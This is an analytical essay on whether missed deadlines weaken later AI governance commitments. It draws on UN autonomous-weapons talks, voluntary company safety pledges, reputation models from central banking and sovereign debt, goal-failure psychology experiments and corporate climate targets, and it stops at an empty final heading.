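# Do Missed Deadlines Weaken Later AI Safety Commitments?

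## Dated targets in AI governance and what counts as missing one

A dated target is a stated outcome with a calendar date by which someone is to reach it. Central banks announce an inflation rate and the year in which they expect to reach it, and the United Nations adopted development goals for 2015 and then another set for 2030. In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, campaigners, governments and companies now attach dates to treaties, legal duties and the publication of safety plans. Many of these dates pass before the outcome is reached. Each missed target may make the next promise weaker, less likely to be made or less likely to be believed. Setting the target may also have helped before the date passed, by prompting people to work on something they would otherwise have left alone. No known study directly measures either effect for AI, so most of the evidence has to come from fields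 with longer records.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a treaty by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to continue talks until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Two days later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", according to *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post. His term ends in December 2026, and when he spoke the UN had not yet chosen his successor, who will inherit the new deadline. If missed deadlines do weaken later ones, the Barbados deadline was already weaker when he announced it.

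Governments and companies are still making new AI commitments. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The same month, technology executives signed a voluntary accord to police themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). These examples reveal little about whether missed deadlines weaken later commitments, because each new promise could still be weaker than the last.

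### Who sets the date and who must meet it

Deadlines in AI governance differ in who sets them and who has to meet them. An outside demand comes from people who cannot meet it themselves. In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society asked governments to agree on international prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026 (*Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025). An official deadline comes from someone who holds an office in the process but has no vote in it. Guterres, for example, urged negotiating states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026 (*Lethal Autonomous Weapon System 'Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned'*, 2025).

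An organisation can promise to meet a deadline itself, as sixteen did in Seoul in May 2024 when they undertook to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves the text. A legislature can also set a legal date in a statute. The European Union's AI Act specifies when each group of duties begins to apply, and changing those dates requires further legislation.

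Whose credibility suffers from a missed date depends on who set it and who agreed to it. A company or government that misses a date it promised to meet has broken its promise. When governments miss a date that campaigners demanded, they have broken no promise because they never accepted it, and observers learn mostly how much influence the campaign had. Deadlines announced by officials are harder to classify. UN Secretary-General Guterres could not conclude a treaty himself, and states had not agreed to his timetable, but a run of missed dates might still teach diplomats to disregard the next one a secretary-general sets. A legal date binds firms, but the legislature can also lose credibility if it keeps changing the date.

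Some AI commitments, called capability triggers, fall due when an AI system reaches a stated ability rather than on a set date. OpenAI, for example, has committed to halting further development of a model with critical cyber-offence ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company can fail to act on a trigger, but no one can detect the failure just by checking whether a date has passed.

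### Credibility

The economist Alan Blinder, a former senior official at the US Federal Reserve, supplied the usual definition of credibility: a central bank has it if people "believe it will do what it says". *Central bank credibility and inflation expectations* (Issler and Soares, 2022) credits Blinder with bringing the literature to a consensus on this definition. An earlier version, quoted in Ehrmann (2024), includes the condition that people believe the bank even though it is "bound by no rule and may have an incentive to renege". That condition fits AI commitments well, because hardly any are enforceable and developers have an obvious incentive to renege whenever a rival is about to release a stronger model.

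Ehrmann distinguishes credibility from reputation and trust, which economists often conflate with it. Reputation is the opinion people hold of an institution, usually based on what it has done. Trust is broader. Ehrmann uses the definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which covers whether citizens think an institution is efficient, fair and honest, and whether they think it keeps its promises. A company with a poor reputation can therefore be credible on a single promise that it can easily keep.

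A state's or company's credibility is the degree to which others believe it will do what it says. A competitor deciding whether to match a firm's restraint and a campaigner deciding whether to picket its offices may hold quite different beliefs about the same promise, and a missed deadline could change the beliefs of only one of them.

Economists can measure a central bank's credibility. Issler and Soares used a monthly survey of professional forecasters in Brazil to estimate what they expected inflation to be twelve months ahead, with a 95 per cent confidence interval. They counted the bank as credible in any month when the official target lay inside the interval. By this measure, it was credible 65 per cent of the time from January 2007 to April 2017, with a long exception from mid-2013 to mid-2016. A less precise estimate of beliefs widens the interval and so makes the bank look more credible.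 AI governance has no comparable measure, because there is no monthly survey of what diplomats expect of a treaty, let alone one covering the periods before and after a deadline.

### What counts as a miss

A target is missed when its date passes without the stated outcome, whatever the reason. Fault is deliberately left out of this definition, so a state that never tried and a state whose proposal another state vetoed have both missed the target. Evidence is needed to tell whether observers judge the two differently.

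Whether a target was missed therefore depends heavily on the stated outcome, which can change as people restate it. In a 2023 policy paper, Guterres recommended that states "conclude" a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026, a passage quoted by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. In May 2025 he again asked for its "conclusion". By November 2026, an Associated Press reporter, in a story carried by ABC News, was describing the deadline as one for launching negotiations. Treaty talks can take years to conclude. The fair test is the wording that the person who set the date published before it fell due, not a later paraphrase, however well informed.

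A near miss is a miss in which the party delivers part of the outcome, or delivers all of it slightly late. Whether a result counts as one can depend on which version of the target is used. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has a headline demand for an operational agreement with robust enforcement. Its answers to frequent questions suggest that by the end of 2026 states might begin work on a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or that a group of willing governments might launch negotiations through a joint ministerial statement. If such a statement appeared on 30 December 2026, it would be a near miss at best under the headline demand but a success under the answers.

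A postponement occurs when the party responsible for a target replaces its date with a later one, before or after the original date passes. It often coincides with a miss, since the original date still passes without the outcome, but in a postponement someone has admitted the delay and set a new date. The Geneva decision fits this category badly. States had never accepted the 2026 date, so they had no date of their own to postpone, and the 2028 date is for a smaller outcome. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that experts will report back in 2028 and that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Counting the decision as a postponement would record a two-year delay but overlook the weaker outcome.

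Quiet abandonment is harder to document because the party stops mentioning the date without meeting or replacing it. On 24 November Guterres told the Security Council that states should urgently launch negotiations on autonomous weapons. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) includes no deadline for this. One news summary is weak evidence that he has given up on deadlines for weapons, but quiet abandonment would probably look like this early on.

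Silence from companies is just as hard to interpret. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it preferred not to describe its security in public.

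### Before the date and after it

Setting a deadline and missing it can have opposite effects. The deadline might lead people to do a year of useful work sooner, but missing it might then lead them to ignore the next one. Whether the deadline was worth setting would depend on the size of each effect.

Judging whether a target changed a party's behaviour before its date requires knowing what the party would have done without it. The red lines organisers, for instance, held six workshops in five countries within six months of their launch, but a campaign with no date might have held the same workshops. Similarly, Wang and colleagues cannot tell whether companies changed their conduct after making the White House promises or merely signed up to what they were already doing. They recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment.

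A later commitment is the next promise made after a miss, either by the same party or on the same subject. We assess it on four measures. Ambition is how much would change if the party kept the promise. Participation covers who signs and how much of the relevant activity they account for. Precision is whether an outsider could tell if the party had delivered, and compliance is whether the party does deliver.

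Precision tends to get the least attention, but it deserves more. The White House text had eight commitments, none with a criterion for deciding whether a company had met it, so Wang and colleagues had to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score anything. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The same conduct would have earned different scores under vaguer promises or a more lenient rubric.

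The measures can also move in opposite directions. Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple a year later. The earlier signatories tended to score higher, so average compliance fell as participation rose. The trade-off between ambition and compliance is easier to misread. A party that misses a target may promise less the next time and keep its word, and its perfect record would then be a sign of damage or, more charitably, of having learned what it can do. Judging whether later commitments are weaker or stronger takes all four measures. None of them captures the promises that a discouraged party never makes, so the number of new commitments matters as well as their quality.

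### Why a raw correlation proves little

A selection problem can make weaker promises follow missed targets more often than met ones, even if the misses have no effect on later commitments. Some goals are harder than others, and parties miss hard goals more often. They also retreat from hard goals more often, whether or not they have just missed a date.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Of a hundred goals, half are hard and half are easy. Parties miss 80 per cent of the hard goals and 20 per cent of the easy ones. The next promise is weaker after 60 per cent of the hard goals and 20 per cent of the easy ones, whether or not the party missed the goal.

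| | Missed | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Hard goals | 40, with 24 weaker promises after | 10, with 6 weaker promises after |
| Easy goals | 10, with 2 weaker promises after | 40, with 8 weaker promises after |
| All goals | 50, with 26 weaker promises after (52%) | 50, with 14 weaker promises after (28%) |

Missing a deadline does no harm in this example, although the gap between 52 and 28 per cent looks like strong evidence that it does. Like difficulty, a change of government or a war could create such a gap by both causing the missed target and weakening the next commitment. The bias need not always run in this direction. Cautious parties may choose dates they are sure to meet, and someone with no responsibility for the outcome can name an unrealistically early one.

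Selection effects also arise because companies choose whether to sign. The six highest-scoring companies in the study by Wang and colleagues were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The commitments may have made them careful, or companies that were already careful may be more likely to join such bodies and sign early.

Better evidence would come from comparing goals of similar difficulty, studying misses caused by something outside the party's control, or tracking what people believed just before and after a deadline. There have been few chances for this in AI, because only a handful of deadlines have come due.

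### Why the evidence comes from central banks and development goals

Inflation targets come closest to meeting those requirements. The outcome is a published number, and many central banks have targets and often miss them, sometimes because of oil prices outside their control. Surveys like the Brazilian one record expectations every month, so researchers can see whether they stayed at the target when inflation moved away from it.

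Central banks differ greatly from AI governance, though. A central bank can act alone by setting interest rates. The Geneva talks require consensus, so any member state can block an agreement, and a missed deadline there may be weak evidence of the other states' intentions. Public belief in an inflation target also helps a central bank meet it. The Economics Observatory, a British site that explains economic research, describes how firms setting prices and workers asking for wages act on the inflation they expect, and so help to bring it about. A treaty has at most a weaker version of this effect, since a state may be more willing to sign if it expects others to sign and comply. Lost credibility should therefore hurt a central bank more directly than a treaty campaign, so findings about inflation may overstate the damage to AI commitments.

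Delay can do harm in AI governance even if everyone still believes in the goal, because an agreement reached three years late has to cover different systems. An inflation target of 2 per cent, by contrast, means much the same thing if the central bank reaches it three years late.

The UN's development goals are politically closer to AI treaties. Governments adopted them jointly, with no penalty for failure, and followed them in 2015 with a new set for 2030, so the later commitment is unusually easy to examine. Because so many countries faced the same deadline, researchers can also compare those that missed their targets with those that met them. But progress on child deaths or school enrolment comes in degrees, so a country can miss a target and still achieve a great deal, whereas a partly completed AI treaty may be worth very little. Countries also lost nothing when a neighbour met a target,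 but an AI company that keeps a promise to slow down is at a disadvantage if a competitor breaks the same promise, which gives the company a reason to abandon its own.

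## What observers infer from a missed date

A missed date can weaken later commitments by changing what others believe about the party that missed it. Rival companies, voters and other governments cannot directly see whether a party is serious, meaning that it would do the work its promise requires, but they can see whether the promised outcome arrived on time. A miss should make them less confident that the party is serious if an unserious party was more likely to miss than a serious one, and the bigger that difference, the more their confidence should fall.

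### How far a miss should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the size of the fall. Let b be an observer's belief, before the date, that the party is serious. Let s be the chance that a serious party misses the target, and u the chance that an unserious party does. After a miss, the belief becomes:

b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × u)

The part before the division sign is the chance that the party is serious and misses anyway. The part in brackets is the total chance of a miss, whether or not the party is serious.

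A missed date can lower an observer's confidence much more when the target was easy, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the observer is initially 60 per cent sure that the party is serious. If serious parties miss a hard target 70 per cent of the time and unserious ones 95 per cent of the time, a miss lowers that belief to 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.38), or about 53 per cent. If serious parties miss an easy target 10 per cent of the time and unserious ones 90 per cent of the time, a miss lowers it to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.36), or about 14 per cent.

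| | Hard target | Easy target |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the party is serious, before the date | 60% | 60% |
| The same belief after a miss | 53% | 14% |
| The same belief after a success | 90% | 93% |
| Chance the observer gives the party of meeting the target, before the date | 20% | 58% |
| Chance the observer gives it of meeting the next one like it, after a miss | 18% | 21% |

The bottom two rows show credibility, which depends on both what the party can do and what it intends. Missing a hard target lowers credibility only slightly because it was low to begin with. The observer gave the first target a one-in-five chance of being met and gives the next one a slightly lower chance.

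Six misses of the hard target lower the belief from 60 per cent to about 19 per cent, if each miss is independent of the others. Meeting the seventh target would bring it back to 59 per cent, because one success shifts the belief more than one miss does.

Treating misses as independent is a strong assumption, because the same obstacle often causes every miss in a run. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a lasting obstacle, such as a state that will always use its veto, blocks serious and unserious parties alike on every date. Without the obstacle, serious parties miss each date 25 per cent of the time and unserious ones 87.5 per cent. The chance of a single miss is the same as before, 70 per cent for serious parties and 95 per cent for unserious ones. But six misses in a row now leave the belief that a party is serious at about 54 per cent, because the run is mostly evidence of the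 obstacle. How much a series of missed treaty dates should damage a state's credibility may therefore depend on how far the misses shared a cause, which outsiders seldom know.

The party that made a commitment can also change between one deadline and the next. *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2021) models a government whose hidden type switches back and forth between one that cannot default on its debt and one that can. Lenders therefore learn less from old defaults than from recent ones, and a country that has defaulted pays lower interest as time passes. An election or a new chief executive could likewise make an old missed deadline less informative about whether an AI promise will be kept.

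Observers who are already nearly certain change their minds less after a missed date. Someone 95 per cent sure that a party is serious would still be 68 per cent sure after it missed the easy target, while the observer who started at 60 per cent would fall to 14. Bocola, Dovis and colleagues make the same point about central banks in *Monetary policy without an anchor*: people who are quite sure what kind of policymaker they face learn less from each new decision.

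### The inflation models behind the idea

Game theorists first used this kind of reasoning to explain how an established firm could deter smaller challengers who were unsure how it would respond. In *Inflation and Reputation* (1984, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1985), Backus and Driffill applied it to governments that promise low inflation. In *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (1986), Barro then worked out a version in which a large public simply forecasts inflation as well as it can.

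In Barro's model, the public does not know whether the policymaker is committed to zero inflation. A committed policymaker always delivers it. An uncommitted one is tempted by surprise inflation, which temporarily raises output, but may hold back because people who have seen it once will expect it from then on, and the benefit will disappear. When inflation is zero, the public's estimate of the probability that the policymaker is committed rises from α to α ÷ (α + (1 − α) × p), where p is the chance that an uncommitted policymaker would also have delivered zero. If α is 60 per cent and p is 80 per cent, the estimate rises only to 65 per cent. One burst of high inflation lowers it to zero for the rest of the term, because a committed policymaker never inflates.

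An uncommitted policymaker therefore has good reason to imitate a committed one, especially early on. If the term is long enough, the discount rate is 10 per cent a period and the public starts out only 10 per cent confident that the policymaker is committed, the imitation is perfect until two periods before the end, and until then the public learns nothing from good results. Afterwards the chance of cheating rises each period. The public's confidence also rises as long as inflation stays at zero, but the two changes cancel out, so expected inflation does not fall. Barro found this result puzzling.

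Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, describe an earlier model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player builds a good reputation while little is at stake and exploits it when the stakes rise. This is a reason for caution about AI developers that have kept a series of easy promises. A company could publish every safety document on time and still abandon the first commitment that delayed a profitable model.

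Barro's harsh penalty for one lapse carries over less well. His committed policymaker never fails, so s is zero and any miss proves a lack of commitment. A fully committed state can still miss a treaty date, as can happen under the consensus rule in Geneva. The observers also differ. Barro objected to models that treat the public as a single strategic player, as Backus and Driffill's *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime* (1985) does. He argued that no individual among millions gains by misrepresenting what they expect. AI developers have only a few close rivals, and a rival might well gain by exaggerating its distrust to excuse dropping its own promise.

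Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, warned that reputational models tend either to allow many outcomes or to give answers that depend heavily on minor assumptions about who knows what. They are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for predicting how much damage a missed deadline will do.

### Other explanations for a miss

Observers may decide that the party tried to meet the date but could not. Downs and Jones report Abram and Antonia Chayes's view that most treaty violations come from ambiguous wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and that calculated cheating is much rarer. An observer who accepts such an excuse in effect raises s, the chance that a serious party would miss the date, so the observer's belief in the party's seriousness falls less. The party's credibility may fall anyway, because it may be unable to deliver next time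 too. Downs and Jones add that parties partly control these excuses. A company that never hires enough safety staff can truthfully say that it lacked the people to finish on time.

A missed deadline is easier to excuse when everyone can see the outside event blamed for it. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, by the economists Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck, starts from the historical pattern that countries default in identifiably bad times, usually on only part of their debt, and can usually borrow again soon afterwards. Lenders seem to excuse a default when they can see what caused it. People following AI policy can see an election or a war just as easily, but it is much harder to establish whether that event caused a particular missed deadline.

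Sometimes observers cannot tell why a target was missed. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, analyses a central bank whose inflation is above target. The bank may be rightly letting part of a price shock through, or its real target may have drifted without its noticing. In the model both explanations produce the same data, so u and s are equal and the observer learns nothing from any number of misses. Talks under a consensus rule could create a similar problem. A state that privately opposes a treaty does not have to block it if another state will, and its public record may then look much like that of a state that supported the treaty.

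The date itself may have been unrealistic. If a campaign names a year by which no government could plausibly finish, serious and unserious governments will both miss it. The miss is then almost no evidence of how serious a government was, though it is some evidence about the judgement of whoever chose the year.

Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, explains why a miss that everyone expected should do no further harm. Observers expect a state with a good reputation to keep a promise even when doing so is fairly burdensome, and a state with a bad reputation to give up sooner. The state's choice reveals which kind it is only when the burden is heavy enough to make the second kind break the promise but not the first. Observers therefore learn little when a country in a civil war neglects an environmental treaty, and Iceland would gain no reputation from keeping a promise not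 to invade Lesotho.

Evidence from sovereign debt supports this. Tomz (2007), in *Reputation and International Cooperation*, studied three centuries of lending and found that investors' opinions of governments rose or fell when those governments acted contrary to expectations. If diplomats already expected a treaty date to be missed, missing it should have changed few minds, but they would still bring their original scepticism to the next date.

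Observers may also conclude that others will not comply. Suppose a treaty is worth having only if ten states join, each state decides independently, and observers think each is 90 per cent likely to join. The chance that all ten join is about 35 per cent. If a missed date lowers the estimate for each state to 85 per cent, the chance that all ten join drops to about 20 per cent, and a government that would join only if the others did has much less reason to prepare. Vansteenberghe describes a related doubt among forecasters, who cannot predict how many other people will stop planning around the announced inflation target. For AI safety this may be the most damaging conclusion observers can draw, since it could discourage even parties whose intentions nobody questions.

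### One reputation or several

The damage from a missed date spreads further if a party has one reputation for everything it promises than if it has a separate one for each subject. Many scholars of international relations had assumed that a state has a single reputation, so breaking any agreement would make it a less attractive partner in all others. Downs and Jones objected that the same state often keeps some kinds of agreement far more reliably than others, and that its partners would be foolish to ignore the pattern. In their example, the United States was behind on its UN dues but paid its NATO bills, and officials at each organization planned according to its record there.

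Downs and Jones argue that when a state breaks one agreement, trust in its commitment to another should fall only if two conditions hold. The burdens of keeping both agreements must rise and fall for the same or similar reasons, and the state must value the other agreement no more than the one it broke. When Haitian security forces turned back American troops on a UN mission, one US policymaker reportedly called it a blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that Germany needed reassurance about the US commitment to protect it, because no German official would have thought the United States valued the two commitments equally.

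Guzman accepted that states might have several reputations but denied that this makes reputation unimportant. If a state's reputation in trade depends only on its trade record, each broken trade promise damages that reputation more than it would damage a general reputation based on a longer record. He left open how much a state's conduct on one subject affects its reputation on others. In a review of his 2008 book, *How International Law Works*, which developed the theory further, Rachel Brewster questioned whether the reputation belongs to the state or to the government in office. The distinction matters if a new government can disown its predecessor's deadline.

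Tomz's evidence cannot settle the dispute because it comes mainly from debt. He found little sign that lenders punished defaulters with trade sanctions or military threats, but Downs and Jones would not count such penalties as reputational. A government that imposes sanctions over a weapons breach is trying to force a change of conduct, and may still trust the other side to repay its loans.

More recently, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a leader's choices at home can shape expectations abroad when the costs at stake resemble those of an international crisis and the domestic issue is prominent enough. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of recent books, describes an important step towards consensus that reputation matters, within limits that the books try to define.

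On this view, the stalled talks on autonomous weapons should damage a general AI agreement to the extent that both face the same obstacles. Military rivalry probably affects both, but a veto in Geneva would matter less to an agreement that states could adopt by majority vote. A missed date may hurt AI developers more than states. Downs and Jones expect others to judge a new state, which has a short record, as a whole until they have seen enough to tell its promises apart. The same probably applies to young companies, so a missed date for publishing a safety framework could make outsiders doubt a company's promises on security as well.

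### When the date discredits the person who announced it

Scholars have argued that climate deadlines can damage the credibility of the people who announce them. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimated that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. Headlines reported this as 12 years to avoid catastrophe. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) warned that if the expected disaster did not arrive on time, people might treat scientists as having cried wolf. They expected the effects of warming to be mostly gradual and intermittent, with no sudden change at the deadline.

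They also worried that governments would extend the deadline without cutting emissions faster, and they wanted the IPCC to challenge the 12-year claim openly. A government could decide that a temporary overshoot of 1.5°C was acceptable, or cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which would delay warming but leave the carbon dioxide in the air. Either choice would let policymakers avoid appearing to fail.

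The climate blog HotWhopper (2019) replied that governments are to blame for a missed deadline, since scientists have given ample warning. It added that scientists should put up with attacks if the alternative is being blamed for letting disaster happen. *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* (Wagner and Samaras, 2019) also defended concrete, realistic deadlines because they prompt action.

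HotWhopper is right about who deserves the blame, but observers may still make the inference that Asayama and colleagues feared. Someone who read the IPCC's estimate would have no reason to expect a catastrophe in 2030 and should not lose faith in scientists if none occurs, but someone who saw only the headlines might. Asayama and colleagues did not measure lost trust, and 2030 has not yet passed, so their warning remains a prediction.

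The climate deadline was also partly a forecast of when harm would arrive, whereas a date for a treaty or a safety plan is a demand that someone act by then. If a treaty date passes, the people who called for it can blame governments for failing to act, and may be no less credible. A campaigner who predicts that AI will cause a catastrophe by a certain year has no such defence if the year passes without one. Campaigns that justify a treaty date with a forecast of disaster risk both a missed deadline and a failed forecast, and the public may remember the forecast better than the demand.

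## What a deadline does to the party that must meet it

A deadline can affect the people who have to meet it even if no outsider notices whether they did. It may make them work faster beforehand, and missing it may make them try harder or give up. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on individuals, but the record of more than a thousand companies with climate targets due in 2020 provides a rare test on organisations.

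### Before the date

People who negotiate against a deadline, such as unions and employers, often settle just before it, a pattern economists call the deadline effect. In a sample of lawsuits that Williams studied in 1983, 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 per cent on the day itself. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found in 1988 that agreements also bunched near the deadline in laboratory experiments with a fixed bargaining time. Changing the bargaining conditions affected this bunching much less than it affected other parts of the outcome.

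Bunching does not prove that deadlines produce agreements, since people who would have settled anyway may simply wait until the last minute. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports a better test, an experiment comparing tighter and looser deadlines. First proposals and concessions were much the same under different levels of time pressure, but when time was short, more pairs failed to agree and fewer settled on an equal split. Time pressure increased failures most among pairs whose first proposals were furthest apart. Governments negotiating over AI weapons also start far apart, so a tight deadline might prevent an agreement, although diplomats have years to negotiate rather than the minutes given to laboratory bargainers.

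Theorists disagree about why people wait. *Optimism, deadline effect, and stochastic deadlines* models bargainers who overrate their own bargaining power. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 pounds, and one of them will be able to take all of it at the deadline. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of being that party, each expects 70 pounds from waiting. No division gives both of them 70, so neither settles early. In the model, this delay disappears if the deadline could arrive at any time and the parties can make offers as often as they like.

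Fanning (2016), in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, instead attributes late deals to reputation. In this model, some bargainers refuse to lower their demands, and flexible ones gain by imitating them, so each side holds out, hoping the other will give way. They do this even when they are unsure when the deadline will arrive, so a vaguer date might not bring agreement forward. In both models, a deadline gives negotiators a reason to put off concessions, so a treaty text may show little progress until very late.

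Damiano, Li and Suen (2010), in *Optimal Deadlines for Agreements*, analyse negotiations in which delay does harm but can also produce information that improves the decision. If the deadline for an AI agreement is too early, governments could therefore commit themselves before they know which systems they need to control.

Bargainers in laboratory experiments lose the chance to agree when they run out of time, and parties to a lawsuit must go to trial. Most treaty dates have no such consequence. Diplomats who miss one can usually schedule more talks, as they did in Geneva, so the deadline effect should be weaker for them. It should be weaker still if the date matters to only one side. For example, governments that dislike a timetable set by a departing secretary-general can wait for a successor.

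### After a failed goal

People who set goals for themselves generally do better than people who set none. Soman and Cheema (2004), in *When goals are counterproductive*, proposed, and found in two experiments, that people who miss a goal can go on to perform worse than people who never had one. They argued that this happens when people see the miss as a failure, which demotivates and upsets them. Sharif and Shu (2019), in *Nudging persistence after failure through emergency reserves*, describe the result most relevant to deadlines, in which participants who missed a deadline took longer to hand in an assignment than those who had set no deadline.

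Some of that gap may be a selection effect, since slow workers miss more deadlines. Experiments on dieting avoid this problem because the researchers decide who believes they have failed. In a 1976 study that Sharif and Shu also describe, Janet Polivy gave dieters snacks with the same number of calories, but told some that their snack was high in calories and others that it was low. Those who thought they had eaten the high-calorie snack ate more ice cream afterward. Psychologists call this the "what-the-hell" effect.

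After an industrial laundry company introduced a largely symbolic award for good attendance, workers with previously good records became late more often once they had missed a single day. Reminders can also backfire. Andrieş and Walker (2022), in *When the message hurts*, sent text messages to savers in Romania. Among people who received no messages, those with a savings goal saved more than those without one. But the messages led people with goals, especially high ones, to save less, perhaps by reminding them that their goals were unrealistic. Campaigners who keep publicising an approaching date that a government already expects to miss may risk discouraging it in the same way.

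Cochran and Tesser also studied people who give up after violating a goal. According to PsyBlog's *The What-The-Hell Effect*, the risk of giving up is greatest with short-term goals and with goals to stop doing something. If this applies to AI companies, one lapse may weaken a promise to hold back dangerous models more than a promise to publish a document, because a company that has already released one such model may see little point in holding back the next.

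Sharif and Shu cite research in which people who blamed a failure on causes they could not control, or that would not change, were more likely to withdraw and lower their goals. An excuse can therefore help a party's reputation but reduce its effort. A government that blames another state's veto for a missed treaty date may persuade outsiders that it was serious, but its own negotiators may stop preparing if they believe the veto is permanent.

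Sharif and Shu's experiments suggest that how people label a setback affects what they do next. In a field study, some people had a goal of reaching a daily step count on five days a week, and others had a goal of seven days with two emergency skips. Both goals required five days, but people with skips were more likely to carry on after missing a day.

Failure can also make people try harder. Brunstein and Gollwitzer studied students who were committed to becoming physicians or computer scientists. Those who failed a task relevant to their chosen profession did better on the next relevant task and worse on an unrelated one. The effect vanished if they received social recognition in between. An AI company that thinks of itself as the careful one might likewise work harder after missing a safety deadline, unless it received praise for something else in the meantime.

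### Why firms and states may react differently

In these experiments, the same person set a goal, failed to meet it and decided what to do next. In an organisation, different people may do each of these things. For example, a chief executive might announce a safety target, a small team work on it, and a board that felt no disappointment at the failure decide the next budget. Ministers and executives may also leave before the deadline, and their successors can treat a miss as someone else's failure.

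An organisation can also set a target for reasons that have little to do with reaching it, such as pleasing investors or heading off regulation. Missing such a target might not demoralise anyone. But a safety team that keeps missing dates may lose people or find it harder to win resources. The experiments are better evidence about such a team than about the organisation as a whole.

A deadline may tempt a company to cheat. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal setting as a motivator of unethical behavior*, found that people with unmet goals behaved unethically more often than people who were trying to do their best, especially if they had fallen just short. Most AI safety commitments let the company judge its own compliance, so a company that narrowly misses a deadline can stretch a definition to count it as met.

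### Company climate targets that ended in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 and had reported their targets to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of either a company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24 per cent.

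A target counted as failed if the company reported in 2021 that it had fallen short, and as disappeared if the company had stopped reporting on it earlier without reaching it.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies with a press release on the outcome | Companies with media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

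The failure rate of 8.5 per cent is almost certainly too low. Some companies had replaced their 2020 target with a more ambitious later one, but others were behind schedule and seem to have dropped theirs quietly. Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for 117 of the disappeared targets from the companies' reported emissions, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*. About 63 per cent of those would have been missed. If the same was true of all 320 disappeared targets, then about 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28 per cent, missed their targets, and roughly seven in ten of those misses went unreported. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15 per cent of them happened in 2020.

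Even the companies that told CDP about a failure usually left it out of their sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found reports for 78 of these 88 companies. Only 26 acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "missed".

Investors and rating agencies hardly reacted either. Compared with companies that met their targets, those that failed saw no significant change in share price over the three days around the news, in the tone of media coverage or in their environmental scores. Their shareholders didn't submit significantly more environmental proposals. With only 88 failures, the tests could have missed a small penalty. Jiang and colleagues also checked whether investors had reacted earlier, when companies first fell behind, or were making allowances for the pandemic or for ambitious targets, but none of these explained the lack of a reaction. However, one rating agency,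 MSCI, gave significantly lower environmental scores to companies that had failed unambitious targets. This fits the argument that missing an easy target reveals more about a party than missing a hard one.

Publicity may have made a difference for the few companies that received it. After headlines about their missed targets, the share prices of Kraft Heinz and FedEx did worse than market movements would predict, by 5.8 and 4.2 per cent respectively, over a period ending ten days after the news. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are too few to rule out other causes. All three companies whose failures reached the press had also admitted them in their own reports, so press coverage may penalise companies more for admitting failure than for failing.

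A company could gain from announcing an emissions target and lose nothing measurable by missing it. An earlier version of *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023) estimated that a company's environmental scores rose by 2.1 per cent at one rating agency and 3.9 per cent at another after it set a target.

#### What the companies promised next

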